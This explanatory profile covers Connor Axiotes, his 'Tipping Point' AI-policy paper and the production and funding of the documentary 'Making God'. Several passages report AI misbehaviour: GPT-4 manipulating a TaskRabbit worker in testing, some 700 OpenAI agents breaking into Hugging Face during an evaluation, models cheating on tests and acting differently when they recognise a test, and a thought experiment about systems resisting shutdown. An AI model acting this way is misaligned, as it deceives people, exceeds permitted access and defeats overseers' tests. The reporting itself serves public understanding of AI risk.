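# Connor Axiotes and the AGI-risk documentary "Making God"

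## Who is Connor Axiotes, and what is his part in the film?

Connor Axiotes is a British political communicator who now produces films about the risks of advanced AI. He has worked for a government minister, a free-market think tank and an AI safety company. He is executive producer of "Making God", a feature-length documentary about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match or exceed people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Mike Narouei directs the film. They are making it for viewers with little technical knowledge and hope to sell it to a streaming service such as Netflix. In late November 2026, Axiotes said the film was in its final stages and planned to be finished in early 2027.

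Axiotes is the film's executive producer, which means he raises its money and oversees its business side. He also conducts the interviews and posts the public updates, so outsiders can easily mistake him for the director. In an appeal for funds on the web forum LessWrong, Axiotes (2025) explained that he and Narouei were the whole crew for most of the first interviews, in spring 2025, with Narouei filming and Axiotes asking the questions. The pair later posted another appeal, *Making God's Post Production Aiming for Netflix*, on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects and discuss the proposals in public. There they wrote that Axiotes "leads access and editorial", meaning that he persuades people to sit for interviews and has a say in what the film argues. His influence on the content is therefore probably larger than his title suggests.

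Axiotes and Narouei may also appear on screen. Early clips showed them travelling to interviews, and Michaël Trazzi, a documentary maker who works on the same subject, complained that this distracted from the interviewees. Narouei replied that the clips were for internal use, and that he and Axiotes would appear in the film only where it "adds stakes or clarity".

### AGI, superintelligence and the race

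Definitions of AGI vary, and some overlap with artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far more capable than people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Axiotes has not always distinguished between the two. *Tipping Point* (Axiotes and Bolland, 2023) gave AGI and ASI a single definition, under which both must surpass people at every kind of task they share with people.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, rather than goals that harm people. It is hard partly because engineers do not understand well how their models work inside. Axiotes and Bolland add that a system could be dangerous even if nobody gives it a harmful goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and impossible to reach once the system is switched off. A capable system might therefore gather resources and resist shutdown even though nobody asked it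 to.

If such a system were powerful enough, it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a disaster from which humanity never recovers. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers worldwide harm whether or not humanity could recover. It includes, for example, an engineered pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people and left the survivors to rebuild.

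The race to AGI is the competition among companies and states to build it first. A developer that tests a model for dangerous behaviour for three months instead of a week gives its rivals more time to catch up. Shortly before Axiotes published his 2025 appeal, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was giving testers days to check new models instead of the months they once had. Axiotes put her on his list of people to interview.

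The Free Press Journal reported in *It's Soon* (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, a narrower goal than AGI.

### From Westminster to AI safety

Axiotes started out in politics. In a profile he wrote while at the think tank, he listed two earlier jobs, one as Senior Communications Officer for a Transport Minister and one working on the prime minister's campaign team. He has since described the first job differently. In 2023 he said he had worked for "a member of Parliament", and in the 2025 appeal he said he had been senior communications adviser to a Cabinet minister, making videos and dealing with journalists and television channels. All three descriptions could fit the same job, because British ministers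 are normally members of Parliament, though not every transport minister sits in the Cabinet.

His interest in AI first shows in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. Axiotes was then working on politics and economic policy in London and asking other users for tips before his first conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. Much of what he wrote there was a political insider's advice, such as that safety-minded AI companies should build relationships with legislators and their closest advisers, who would then listen to them when something went wrong. He also thought the field had plenty of dense technical videos and blog posts and too little "Holy Shit Imagine an AI That Does This!!" material. He later set out to fill roughly that gap with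 "Making God", although he has promised a more sober film than the phrase implies.

He moved next to the Adam Smith Institute, a London think tank that argues for free markets, with lower taxes and looser planning rules among its causes. It is secretive about its donors. Tobacco Tactics, in *Adam Smith Institute*, reports that the watchdog group Transparify rated it "highly opaque" in 2016, and that there is evidence of tobacco money behind an institute that has strongly opposed tobacco control. (Axiotes shortens its name to "the ASI", which in discussions of AI usually means superintelligence.)

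At the Adam Smith Institute, Axiotes was Director of Communications and Lead on Resilience and Risk. As communications director, he was a spokesman on the institute's ordinary business. When a chancellor gave a speech on economic growth, the institute published his comment that British decline was an economic reality, however unhelpful it was to talk about it. His work on AI came under the risk role. The producers of CapX's *The big AI debate*, a podcast from another centre-right think tank, introduced him as the institute's Lead on Risk Policy and paired him with their own head of technology. By then or soon after, he was writing regularly about AI. In 2023 his newsletter, *Rules of the Game*, carried a post in March on unaligned AI, one in May on basic income as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI, and one in June on outside auditors for AI models.

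By September 2023 he had left to become strategic communications lead at Conjecture, a London company that does alignment research for profit. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in late 2021 with venture capital. According to Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), Conjecture aims to make AI systems "boundable and corrigible", meaning that people can set limits on what a system can do and correct it when it goes wrong. Leahy, the chief executive, was making the case about AI risk in public, including in that podcast episode, which discussed whether AI poses an existential risk in the near term.

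The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, published *Tipping Point*, which made recommendations on AI safety, in the same month. Axiotes, its first author, already worked for an AI safety company, so the paper did not come from the institute's staff alone. The paper's author note disclosed the job, and he had been writing about AI risk for at least six months by then.

In 2024 he returned to politics, working on that year's general election in the operations team of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and also doing media work for him. This was a different job from the campaign listed in his think-tank profile, which had ended before he wrote the profile. His work for Sunak overlapped with the beginnings of the film, since Narouei dates his own role as its director from March 2024, a year before the main shooting began.

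Axiotes also worked at Apart Research at some point in these years. He has mentioned it only in passing, in a November 2026 message thanking Esben Kran, a colleague there, with whom he remembered "always talking about Making God". Apart runs short research contests and helps newcomers start careers in AI safety. In a funding appeal, it reported more than 3,500 participants in 42 of these contests over two and a half years. Kran later recommended the film to donors and praised Axiotes's dedication to it.

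Shooting began in March 2025, and Axiotes and Narouei have since set up a company, Tail End Films, to make this film and others about the risks of new technology. When seeking donations, Axiotes cited his television appearances, newspaper opinion pieces, and posts on X that drew millions of impressions for Conjecture and the institute. He listed no earlier film, so the director's experience mattered more to prospective donors.

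### Mike Narouei and ControlAI

Narouei came to the film from ControlAI, where he was creative director. The campaign group lobbies lawmakers and runs public campaigns for binding limits on the most powerful AI systems. Its main aim is to stop companies from building superintelligence. Narouei filmed, produced and edited its campaign film *Your Identity Isn't Yours*, about deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people). The makers say it led people to send more than 3,000 letters to British MPs.

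Axiotes lists no post at ControlAI in any of the biographies he has written for the film, though he once wrote of ControlAI and Conjecture together. He was replying to a comment on his *Creating 'Making God'* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter, Caleb, was from a grant-making body called the Long-Term Future Fund but wrote in a personal capacity. He thought the project promising on the whole, but objected to earlier campaigns by organisations where members of the team had worked. Some of the work on deepfakes, and a set of hostile mobile billboards around the British government's AI Safety Summit, seemed to him "low integrity", though he did not know whether Axiotes or Narouei had been involved. Axiotes answered that "we worked on comms with our former employers" but had different views and ways of communicating, and he defended both organisations' communications work as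 good on the whole. "Our former employers" may mean only that Axiotes worked at Conjecture and Narouei at ControlAI.

According to the 2025 appeal, Narouei's films at ControlAI had drawn more than 60 million views in nine months, and he had led a 40-person team on a commercial that cost over £100,000 and drew 32 million "views/engagements" within a month. The appeal also listed his work as artistic director on Trazzi's documentary about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024. Other projects it listed were a live deepfake demonstration at Davos with the physicist Max Tegmark, an animation for the AI safety group Apollo Research, and commercial work for Starbucks, the band Pale Waves and the hotel chain Mandarin Oriental.

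Trazzi had worked with Narouei, and in autumn 2025 he publicly questioned some of this on Manifund. He wrote that he wanted the film to succeed, but asked how many of the views ControlAI had paid for. Narouei had told him that about half the views of *Your Identity Isn't Yours* came from promotion. Trazzi also wrote that Narouei had mostly done motion graphics and editing on Trazzi's SB 1047 film, with only about ten days of art direction.

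In his reply, which Axiotes posted, Narouei accepted the facts but disputed how much they mattered. He said the 32 million figure was for *Your Identity Isn't Yours* and confirmed that about half of that campaign's impressions were paid for, "by design". He said the 60 million was a total across all platforms for his time at ControlAI. He did not divide it into paid and unpaid views, but offered to share the figures on request. He wrote that ten days of art direction was typical for a film of that size. The rest of the list was real but mostly minor. The Apollo Research job lasted three weeks, the Starbucks film was for franchise holders and never public, and the work for Pale Waves was a lyric video.

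Paid promotion is normal in a political campaign, and letters to MPs are arguably a better measure of a campaign than views. But a streaming service would want to know whether audiences will seek out Narouei's work unprompted, and the view totals are much weaker evidence of that than they first appear. A client's testimony is more useful for judging his craft. Chris Akin, who worked with him on the Apollo animation in late 2024, wrote in a comment on Manifund's *Geoffrey Hinton & Yoshua Bengio Interviews Secured, Funding Still Needed* that Narouei's work had been excellent despite tight deadlines, a shifting brief and a technical subject, and that he would certainly hire him again.

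The appeal for post-production money credited Narouei with directing "long-form documentaries", but "Making God" is the first documentary he has directed. When Trazzi asked which ones, Narouei explained that an AI model had added the false claim while the pair were using it to edit their appeal, and he promised to avoid the mistake in future.

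## What has he argued about superintelligence and the race to build it?

Axiotes set out his views most fully in *Tipping Point: On the Edge of Superintelligence*, a 2023 discussion paper he wrote with Eddie Bolland, a former Adam Smith Institute research assistant who was then a first-year undergraduate at Oxford. *Tipping Point* makes recommendations under eleven headings. Some are standard institute policies with a new justification, such as building on the green belt so that AI researchers can afford to live in Britain. Others are more surprising from a free-market think tank, because they would have governments inspect private companies' most advanced projects and sometimes delay them.

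### The argument of "Tipping Point"

Axiotes and Bolland begin with the benefits. Their cautious estimate, from Goldman Sachs, is that AI could add 7% to the world economy. Their optimistic estimate is growth of 30% a year, which no economy has ever sustained. They also hope for faster vaccines, cheap clean energy and earlier diagnosis of disease. They think nearly 99% of AI models do no harm, but they worry about a small number of high-risk uses of a future superintelligence. By their count, fewer than 300 people were working directly on AI safety, compared with tens of thousands making systems more capable.

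To show how a harmless instruction could end in disaster, they imagine an advanced AI system told to make as many pins as it can. The system concludes that it should turn all of Earth's resources into pins, and it removes every obstacle, including humanity. This is an old thought experiment, usually told with paperclips. In their version, the system does not understand that it is making the planet uninhabitable. That weakens the example, since a sceptic can reply that a superintelligence would understand. In the usual version, the system does understand, but it carries on because its goal gives it no reason to keep people alive.

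Their economic argument, taken from a 2014 report by the government's chief scientific adviser, is stronger. Reducing existential risk is a public good, like street lighting. Everyone benefits, including those who pay nothing, so markets supply too little of it. Governments have a similar problem. Each country bears the full cost of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, and one country that refuses to cooperate could endanger the rest. This argument gave a free-market institute a reason to support regulation as the remedy for a market failure.

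In an earlier Adam Smith Institute blog post, *Why Existential Risks are really really bad*, Axiotes put more of the blame on politicians. He argued that governments neglect unlikely catastrophes because spending on public services wins more votes at the next election. He listed AI as only one of four dangers, alongside climate disaster, nuclear war and pathogens.

The paper's title refers to a table of seven areas in which AI could tip from success into failure. For the labour market, success means large efficiency gains across most sectors, while failure means lasting unemployment as AI takes over mental work. The paper recommends that the government consider a negative income tax, which pays people whose earnings fall below a set level, if unemployment reaches about 10%, a figure it describes as arbitrary.

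According to a footnote, the responses in the table are for use after a failure has happened. That makes sense for unemployment, which a government can measure and then treat, but much less for the row on biology, because the failure there is an engineered pandemic and the response is to restrict access to the technology. Elsewhere in the paper they warn against "creating policy reactively rather than proactively", and their main safety proposals would all apply before anything went wrong.

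### The main proposals

Axiotes and Bolland wanted developers of the largest models to report to a monitoring body at four stages, a scheme they took from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI:

- **Before training**, a company would report how much computing power it planned to use and what it expected the model to be able to do, judging from smaller models.
- **During training**, it would report any large change in computing power and any alarming test result, such as a dangerous new ability in a half-trained model.
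- **Before deployment**, it would report the computing power it had actually used, the results of tests on the finished model, the computing power needed to run it and any plans to train it further.
- **After deployment**, it would report newly discovered high-risk abilities and any large change in the computing power needed to run the model.

A regulator could compare the company's forecast with the later test results to learn how well the company understood what it was building. Reports alone would not stop a training run, so the pair also cite with approval a proposal to require advance permission, in effect a licence, for runs with certain high-risk features. They call their monitoring "unobtrusive", which is hard to reconcile with their statement that it would need access to companies' data, algorithms and computing power.

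They also wanted to make third-party audits compulsory for the largest and riskiest training runs. They modeled these audits on the work of ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, which OpenAI and Anthropic had invited to test early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. In those tests, GPT-4 manipulated a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, into doing a task for it. But OpenAI had given the testers an older version of the model and only some of the data they needed. Axiotes and Bolland concluded that auditors must have complete access and should publish the harms they find.

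They also quoted Beth Barnes, a researcher at ARC Evals, who thought a model should have to pass a safety test before its developer made it more capable, and not only before release, because using it inside the company could be almost as risky as releasing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The attack supported Barnes's view, because an audit just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

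They would put an International Agency for Artificial Intelligence above the national monitors, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would set safety standards, enforce monitoring and audits in member countries, give technical advice, support alignment research and plan for emergencies. They wanted Britain to lead its creation and to bring in rivals such as Russia, arguing that nuclear inspections would never have worked without them. Britain would also seek a joint statement from the five main nuclear powers that they would keep AI out of nuclear weapons facilities.

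They wanted the agency quickly, and said the IAEA had taken eight years to pass its first rules. They counted from 1953, but the IAEA was founded in 1957, as the paper correctly says elsewhere, so the delay was about four years. A larger weakness in the nuclear comparison is that inspectors can look for uranium and the plants that enrich it, whereas a finished AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Large training runs are easier to find because they need so many specialised chips, and the proposal depends heavily on being able to find them.

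Another idea, a "regulatory market", was closer to the institute's usual thinking. The government sets the safety outcomes it wants, private regulators compete to design ways of achieving them, and the government licenses and supervises the best. The hope is that private regulators could pay for scarce experts and keep up with the technology better than civil servants. Axiotes and Bolland don't say who would pay these regulators or who would choose between them. If AI companies did both, the regulators might compete to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

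The largest spending proposal was a British Compute Reserve, which would cost £1 billion over five years, and possibly £10 billion if demand was high enough. The government would sign long-term contracts for cloud computing, which the pair expected to cost at least 70% less than pay-as-you-go. It would then resell the computing power to departments, universities and non-profits, with the largest subsidies going to non-profits working on AI safety.

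To show how fast the demand for computing power was growing, they compared the training of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, with that of GPT-4. They put AlphaGo's training at 1.9 million petaFLOPs (a petaFLOP is a million billion calculations) and GPT-4's at 22 billion. They give the ratio as 1,158, but their own figures make it about 11,600.

Finally, they asked for large local trials of a negative income tax and a smaller trial of a universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount whatever they earn. A basic-income trial announced in England that June was to cover only 30 people. This proposal is the least risky on the list because trials would give the government some evidence before it needed the policy.

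### Could Britain have both growth and safety?

Much of the paper is about getting more AI into Britain, through cheaper computing power, more visas, a corporation tax rate below 25% and lighter rules than the European Union's. Its safety proposals would slow the riskiest projects. Axiotes and Bolland deny that these aims conflict, writing that "we can have our cake and eat it." They argue that Britain can become an "AI superpower" only if its systems are safe, because an unsafe system would endanger the technology's future as well as the public.

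They are right about most AI. A company that makes software for reading hospital scans would benefit from cheap computing power and would never train a model large enough to need an audit. Safety may also make people more willing to use AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, argued in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged their trust.

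The answer is much weaker for the few companies building the most advanced models. The paper treats it as a strategic disadvantage that Google DeepMind runs its largest models in the United States. The pair therefore want to attract to Britain the training runs they consider most dangerous, and then make them slower and more expensive. A company that disliked the audits could train its models elsewhere. The public-good argument explains why it might, since the company would pay for the delay while everyone shared the benefit. The pair partly accept this when they write that audits will need "international buy-in of some kind", and in practice their plan for Britain depends on their international one.

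British ministers now use the same difficulty as a reason not to legislate. On 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on frontier AI (the most advanced models), Constantin reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026). Reynolds said Britain could lose access to these models if it passed such a law, and he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That would give Britain some power over foreign companies, but only if they would rather accept the terms than lose British customers.

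As of early December 2026, outside audits of frontier models in Britain are voluntary, the country has no frontier AI law, and no international agency inspects AI systems. Parliament has two relevant measures before it. In October, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If passed, the clause would give Britain some of the access that Axiotes and Bolland wanted.

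The other measure goes well beyond the paper by Axiotes and Bolland, who had wanted superintelligence provided that it was safe. According to UnHerd (2026), ControlAI, Narouei's former employer, drafted a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister to back it and that the government had refused.

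### Growing distrust of light regulation and of OpenAI

Axiotes had already linked safety to prosperity in his newsletter, "Rules of the Game". He called AI safety work "the only way to transition into a world of abundance" in the subtitle of "Unaligned AI: a nuclear blast without the shell", from March 2023. He added that Elon Musk "might be (somewhat) right", probably referring to the open letter Musk had signed a week earlier, which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

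By early 2024 he was less sure about light regulation. "Tipping Point" had praised the government's approach as "sensible techno-optimist and regulatory-realist". In February 2024, UK ministers promised "agile" regulation and £10 million to train existing regulators in *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, and argued for eventual binding rules on the most advanced systems. The same day, Axiotes published "UK Government decides on 'agile' AI regulation", in which he asked whether a light touch would make Britain more flexible or stop it from protecting itself.

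He also had early doubts about OpenAI. While advising AI companies to get to know legislators, he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that OpenAI arguably had the best government connections, and asked whether it was the right company to shape safety policy. OpenAI's many statements about elections, democracy and hostile states' use of AI prompted him to write about it again in "OpenAI's Politics" (February 2024).

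His view of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed more clearly. In "Tipping Point", Axiotes cited Altman in support of regulation, because Altman had asked the US Senate in May 2023 for a licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits. Two years later to the day, Axiotes published "Sam Altman wants AI regulation no more". He had good grounds for the title. Meyer (2025) reported in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that the company had asked the Trump administration to shield it from state AI laws. At a Senate hearing that May, according to Fortune (2025), Altman stressed that American AI must prevail over an authoritarian version.

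The title no longer describes Altman's position. By July 2026 he was calling for an international body like the IAEA, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). It would resemble the agency in "Tipping Point", except that the United States would lead it. In September he called the US government's voluntary review of OpenAI's next model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Neither statement commits him to the compulsory licences he asked for in 2023.

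### The three premises behind the film

When he appealed for money for "Making God" in April 2025, Axiotes gave three reasons for making it: AI companies seemed to be putting capability before safety, international cooperation on AI seemed to be breaking down, and technical work on alignment might not succeed in time. "Tipping Point" had addressed its recommendations to ministers, but he now hoped a large audience would press politicians to act.

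The evidence on the companies has since become more mixed. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Under these agreements, OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Both companies' arrangements come much closer to the access demanded in "Tipping Point" than anything ARC Evals had in 2023. OpenAI also stopped training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

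All of this is voluntary, however, and the pause came only after the break-in. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when public testers and its own staff disagree about a risk. Commercial pressure also remains. Transformer's opinion piece *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* attributes the race to each company's fear of falling behind the others. Companies are doing more about safety than when Axiotes wrote his appeal, but there is little sign that they would let a rival overtake them for the sake of safety.

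Of his claims, the one that international cooperation is "breaking down" now looks the least accurate. Governments are talking about AI more than it suggests, although they have agreed on little. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two countries would also set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. After a second meeting in November, President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

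The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is similarly weak. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An agency with inspectors still looks distant, though the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is gathering evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.

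The worry about alignment is the best supported, partly because Axiotes claimed only that the work "might" not succeed in time. "Tipping Point" had proposed cash prizes for research into how AI models work inside. Jack Lindsey, a member of Anthropic's team working on that problem, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete explanation had proved difficult. The team will now concentrate on safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Some of its tools already help monitor models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

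Some evidence suggests that developers can train models to behave better. Gray Swan, a security company, found in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of test runs, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. The gap suggests that a developer's choices matter a great deal. But a model that can tell when it is being tested may cheat less in tests than in real use. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), found more signs of that awareness than before.

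## What is "Making God", and how has it been made and paid for?

Axiotes and Narouei planned "Making God" for people who may know nothing about AI except ChatGPT. In his 2025 appeal, Axiotes said the film would first explain recent advances in AI, then cover the race to AGI and the people driving it, especially the chief executives of the biggest AI companies. Experts, campaigners and ordinary citizens would describe their worries.

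He expected this audience to fear losing their jobs more than the end of the world. The film would therefore explain the threat to jobs and how the same AI might help terrorists make a biological weapon. One commenter feared that the pair would confuse deepfakes with global catastrophic risks, and Axiotes promised to keep them separate.

He also promised an "objective and truth-seeking" film that would mainly try to find out whether people should be worried or optimistic. But he wrote in the same appeal that he was already worried and hoped some viewers would protest, contact their legislators or join a movement. A film made with those hopes is not objective, though it can still be accurate and fair to people who disagree.

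By March 2026 the pair had changed the film's emphasis, writing in an update on Manifund that their documentary about AI risk had become "a film about people power". They now wanted to ask whether anyone would stop the race, and whether the public "might demand something better" if it knew what was happening. They apparently no longer treated whether to worry as an open question. The new theme may reach more people, because viewers can object to a few companies making such large decisions with "almost no democratic accountability" without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

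The pair's description of the film's tone also changed, from serious but "optimistic and light-hearted" in autumn 2025 to "darkly comic" by March 2026.

### Filming

Pre-production ran from March 2024 to March 2025 and cost about $38,000. This covered cameras, lights and sound equipment, insurance, flights from London to San Francisco, the first month's accommodation there, and two months' wages while the pair did research and worked on the story. On 24 March 2025, Axiotes announced that shooting had begun. Within about three weeks they had filmed five interviews as a "proof of concept" to show donors what the film could look like.

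Two of the five interviewees were experts on nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles. Rose Chan Loui talked about OpenAI's history as a nonprofit, its board's dismissal of Sam Altman, and public benefit corporations, the legal form that Anthropic uses. Ellen Aprill discussed what a nonprofit's founding mission commits it to and how to value a nonprofit AI lab. Both focused on OpenAI and Altman, and Axiotes told donors that later interviews would cover other companies.

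Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave the broadest of the five interviews. He explained how large language models work and discussed "AI 2027", a forecast he worked on, including when superintelligence might take over remote jobs. He also discussed the races between companies and between the United States and China, and said he hoped developers would slow down. Heather-Rose, who handles government affairs in Los Angeles for the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, spoke about job losses, deepfakes and her efforts to educate members of Congress.

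Axiotes and Narouei filmed Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, handing out leaflets with her volunteers in a San Francisco park. She wants developers to pause work on AI. Axiotes wrote that passers-by seemed interested but most "smiled and carried on with their day".

In May they filmed in New York with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had testified to Congress beside Altman. This time they used four cameras and had nine or ten people on set, including Marcus, Axiotes and Narouei. When Trazzi asked what the shoot had cost, Axiotes replied on Manifund that it was just above $17,000. That was about an eighth of what he and Narouei had raised by the middle of the year.

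Some of the expense came from bad luck. They had less than a week to arrange the shoot, had to fly in from San Francisco, and had to rent a location because Marcus had no office in New York. The rest was deliberate. Axiotes said a Netflix shoot usually costs at least $20,000 and that he would pay the same again. The footage was also useful for fundraising, because donors could see an interview shot to the standard he was promising.

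The first stage of filming ended in June 2025. On 4 July, Axiotes announced that he had "secured" interviews with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI, but this meant only that they had agreed to be interviewed. By the autumn, the two filmmakers listed Hinton's interview as filmed and Bengio's as still to come. In March 2026 they named Hinton but not Bengio. Their lists of interviewees have often mixed people they had filmed with people they hoped to film, so the table separates the two groups.

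| Status in the makers' public updates | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Filmed by mid-April 2025 | Rose Chan Loui, Ellen Aprill, Holly Elmore, Eli Lifland, Heather-Rose |
| Filmed by autumn 2025 | Gary Marcus; Geoffrey Hinton; Will MacAskill, a philosopher; Tom Davidson, an AI researcher |
| Named beside Hinton and Marcus in March 2026, so probably filmed | Stephen Fry, the actor and writer; Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist |
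| Announced as agreed or upcoming, with no later confirmation | Yoshua Bengio; Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times; David Duvenaud, a former team lead at Anthropic; John Sherman, a podcaster |
| Under negotiation, or only hoped for | Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Chris Miller, author of "Chip War"; the journalists Kylie Robison and Kelsey Piper |

Nobody in the first three rows runs an AI company or speaks for one, although the companies' leaders are central to the outline. Axiotes says he has many more interviews that he cannot yet announce, and some may be with company leaders or representatives. The film could also use archive footage of the executives, but then they would have no chance to answer its criticisms.

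### New partners and a later finish

In autumn 2025 the pair planned to stop filming by 31 October and finish editing by January 2026. In March 2026 they were still filming and expected to continue until May. Editing followed in the summer, about eight months later than planned.

In the meantime, the pair's company, Tail End Films, had set up a separate company, Making God Ltd, to own the film. Producers commonly do this so that a buyer can acquire one film and its contracts without the rest of the producer's business. The pair had also agreed to co-produce the film with Insight Film, a British documentary company that made *Scout's Honor* (2023) and *Apollo 13: Survival* (2024), both of which went to Netflix. They hired three senior producers and an assistant producer from Insight, along with an experienced director of photography.

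The partnership probably improved the film's prospects more than any single interview, since neither Axiotes nor Narouei had made a feature before.

### The money

Axiotes first asked the public for £226,500 ($293,046) in April 2025 to pay for three months of work. The largest items were £87,000 for a crew, £41,000 for equipment and £30,000 for accommodation. He and Narouei would receive £15,000 each. The budget had no line for editing, so it did not cover the whole film.

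Austin Chen approved the project for Manifund, although he disagrees with its makers about AI companies. He thinks the companies' leaders, including Altman, are generally doing good work. He later praised Axiotes for being open about his costs.

Axiotes published his accounts in mid-2025 after a donor asked for an update. He had raised £105,242 (about $140,000) over twelve months, less than a third of it through Manifund. Most of the rest came from private donors, one of whom gave £28,000 for equipment and pre-production. He and Narouei had spent about $141,000, everything they had raised, and he estimated that this had paid for about a third of the documentary. In *'Making God'*, Axiotes (2025) gave a higher total of $198,624 towards the original goal, which may include later donations.

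Axiotes estimated that he needed another $150,000 to finish filming and $351,000 for post-production, or about $500,000 in all. But the post-production items he listed add up to $251,000. He may have left something out or mistyped the total. If the list was right, he needed about $400,000. He expected to spend another $100,000 or so on marketing, which he said the estimate didn't include.

That autumn the pair posted their second appeal, for $327,500 to cover post-production. Answering Trazzi's questions on Manifund, Narouei put the cost of the whole project at $1.4 million, including festivals and sales. They had received $350,000 and spent about $300,000. Investors had promised another $400,000, and they still had to raise $650,000. Since March he and Axiotes had taken $70,000 in salaries between them and deferred another $40,000.

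The estimate had roughly doubled in a few months. Narouei explained that the earlier figure would have paid only for a version to show at festivals, and that a streaming service requires much more legal and technical work. Rights to archive footage, for example, cost more if a film will be shown worldwide. This reasonably explains why such films are expensive, but it does not fit what Axiotes had told donors in mid-2025, when he described his estimate as cheap by Netflix standards "but enough to hit that bar". He seems to have underestimated the cost of the film he was promising.

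By 13 March 2026 the pair had "raised or secured" about $1.6 million. This total included donations, co-production finance and private commitments, so they may not have received all of it by then. On 15 July, Axiotes announced that the film was "fully financed at project level" and closed the Manifund page to donations. He did not give a final budget.

### Trazzi's criticisms

Trazzi's long comment in autumn 2025 is the most detailed public criticism of the project. Trazzi, who had spent $157,000 on his own film about SB 1047, added up the $300,000 Axiotes had already raised, the second appeal and the $102,000 festival budget, and got a minimum of about $730,000. In a 2023 survey of 74 British documentary makers, 13% had budgets above £400,000 and 8% above £800,000, which put "Making God" in roughly the top tenth.

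Narouei objected that the survey included very cheap independent films, and said that documentaries made for international sale commonly cost more than $1 million. Both men may be right, because the film is expensive for a British documentary but fairly ordinary for one that a global streaming service might buy. If no such service buys it, the extra spending will be hard to justify.

Trazzi also thought the pair were paying too much to outsource work. They had budgeted $130,000 for a post-production studio, $36,500 for motion graphics and a graphic designer, and $28,000 for a composer and musicians. He said the studio would charge a premium for speed they did not need, and that composers often include the musicians in their fee. He also asked why a project with fixed professional fees needed a $40,000 reserve. Narouei answered that the figures were "ceilings, not targets" and that the studio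 would keep the edit on schedule.

Axiotes's own earlier figures support Trazzi here. In mid-2025 he budgeted $43,000 for an editor, an assistant, colour and sound, about a third of what he later budgeted for a studio to do similar work. The studio was supposed to keep the film on schedule, but the pair fell behind because they kept filming. They have brought in more outside help, from Insight, and found the money for it, but they have not shown publicly that it was good value.

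Another $90,000, or 27% of the post-production budget, was for existing footage. Trazzi accepted most of the $50,000 for news clips and podcasts. He did not accept the $40,000 for stock shots of places such as data centres and political institutions, because he thought the pair could easily film these or pay someone else to film them. Narouei said they preferred to do that and would buy stock footage only where filming was impractical.

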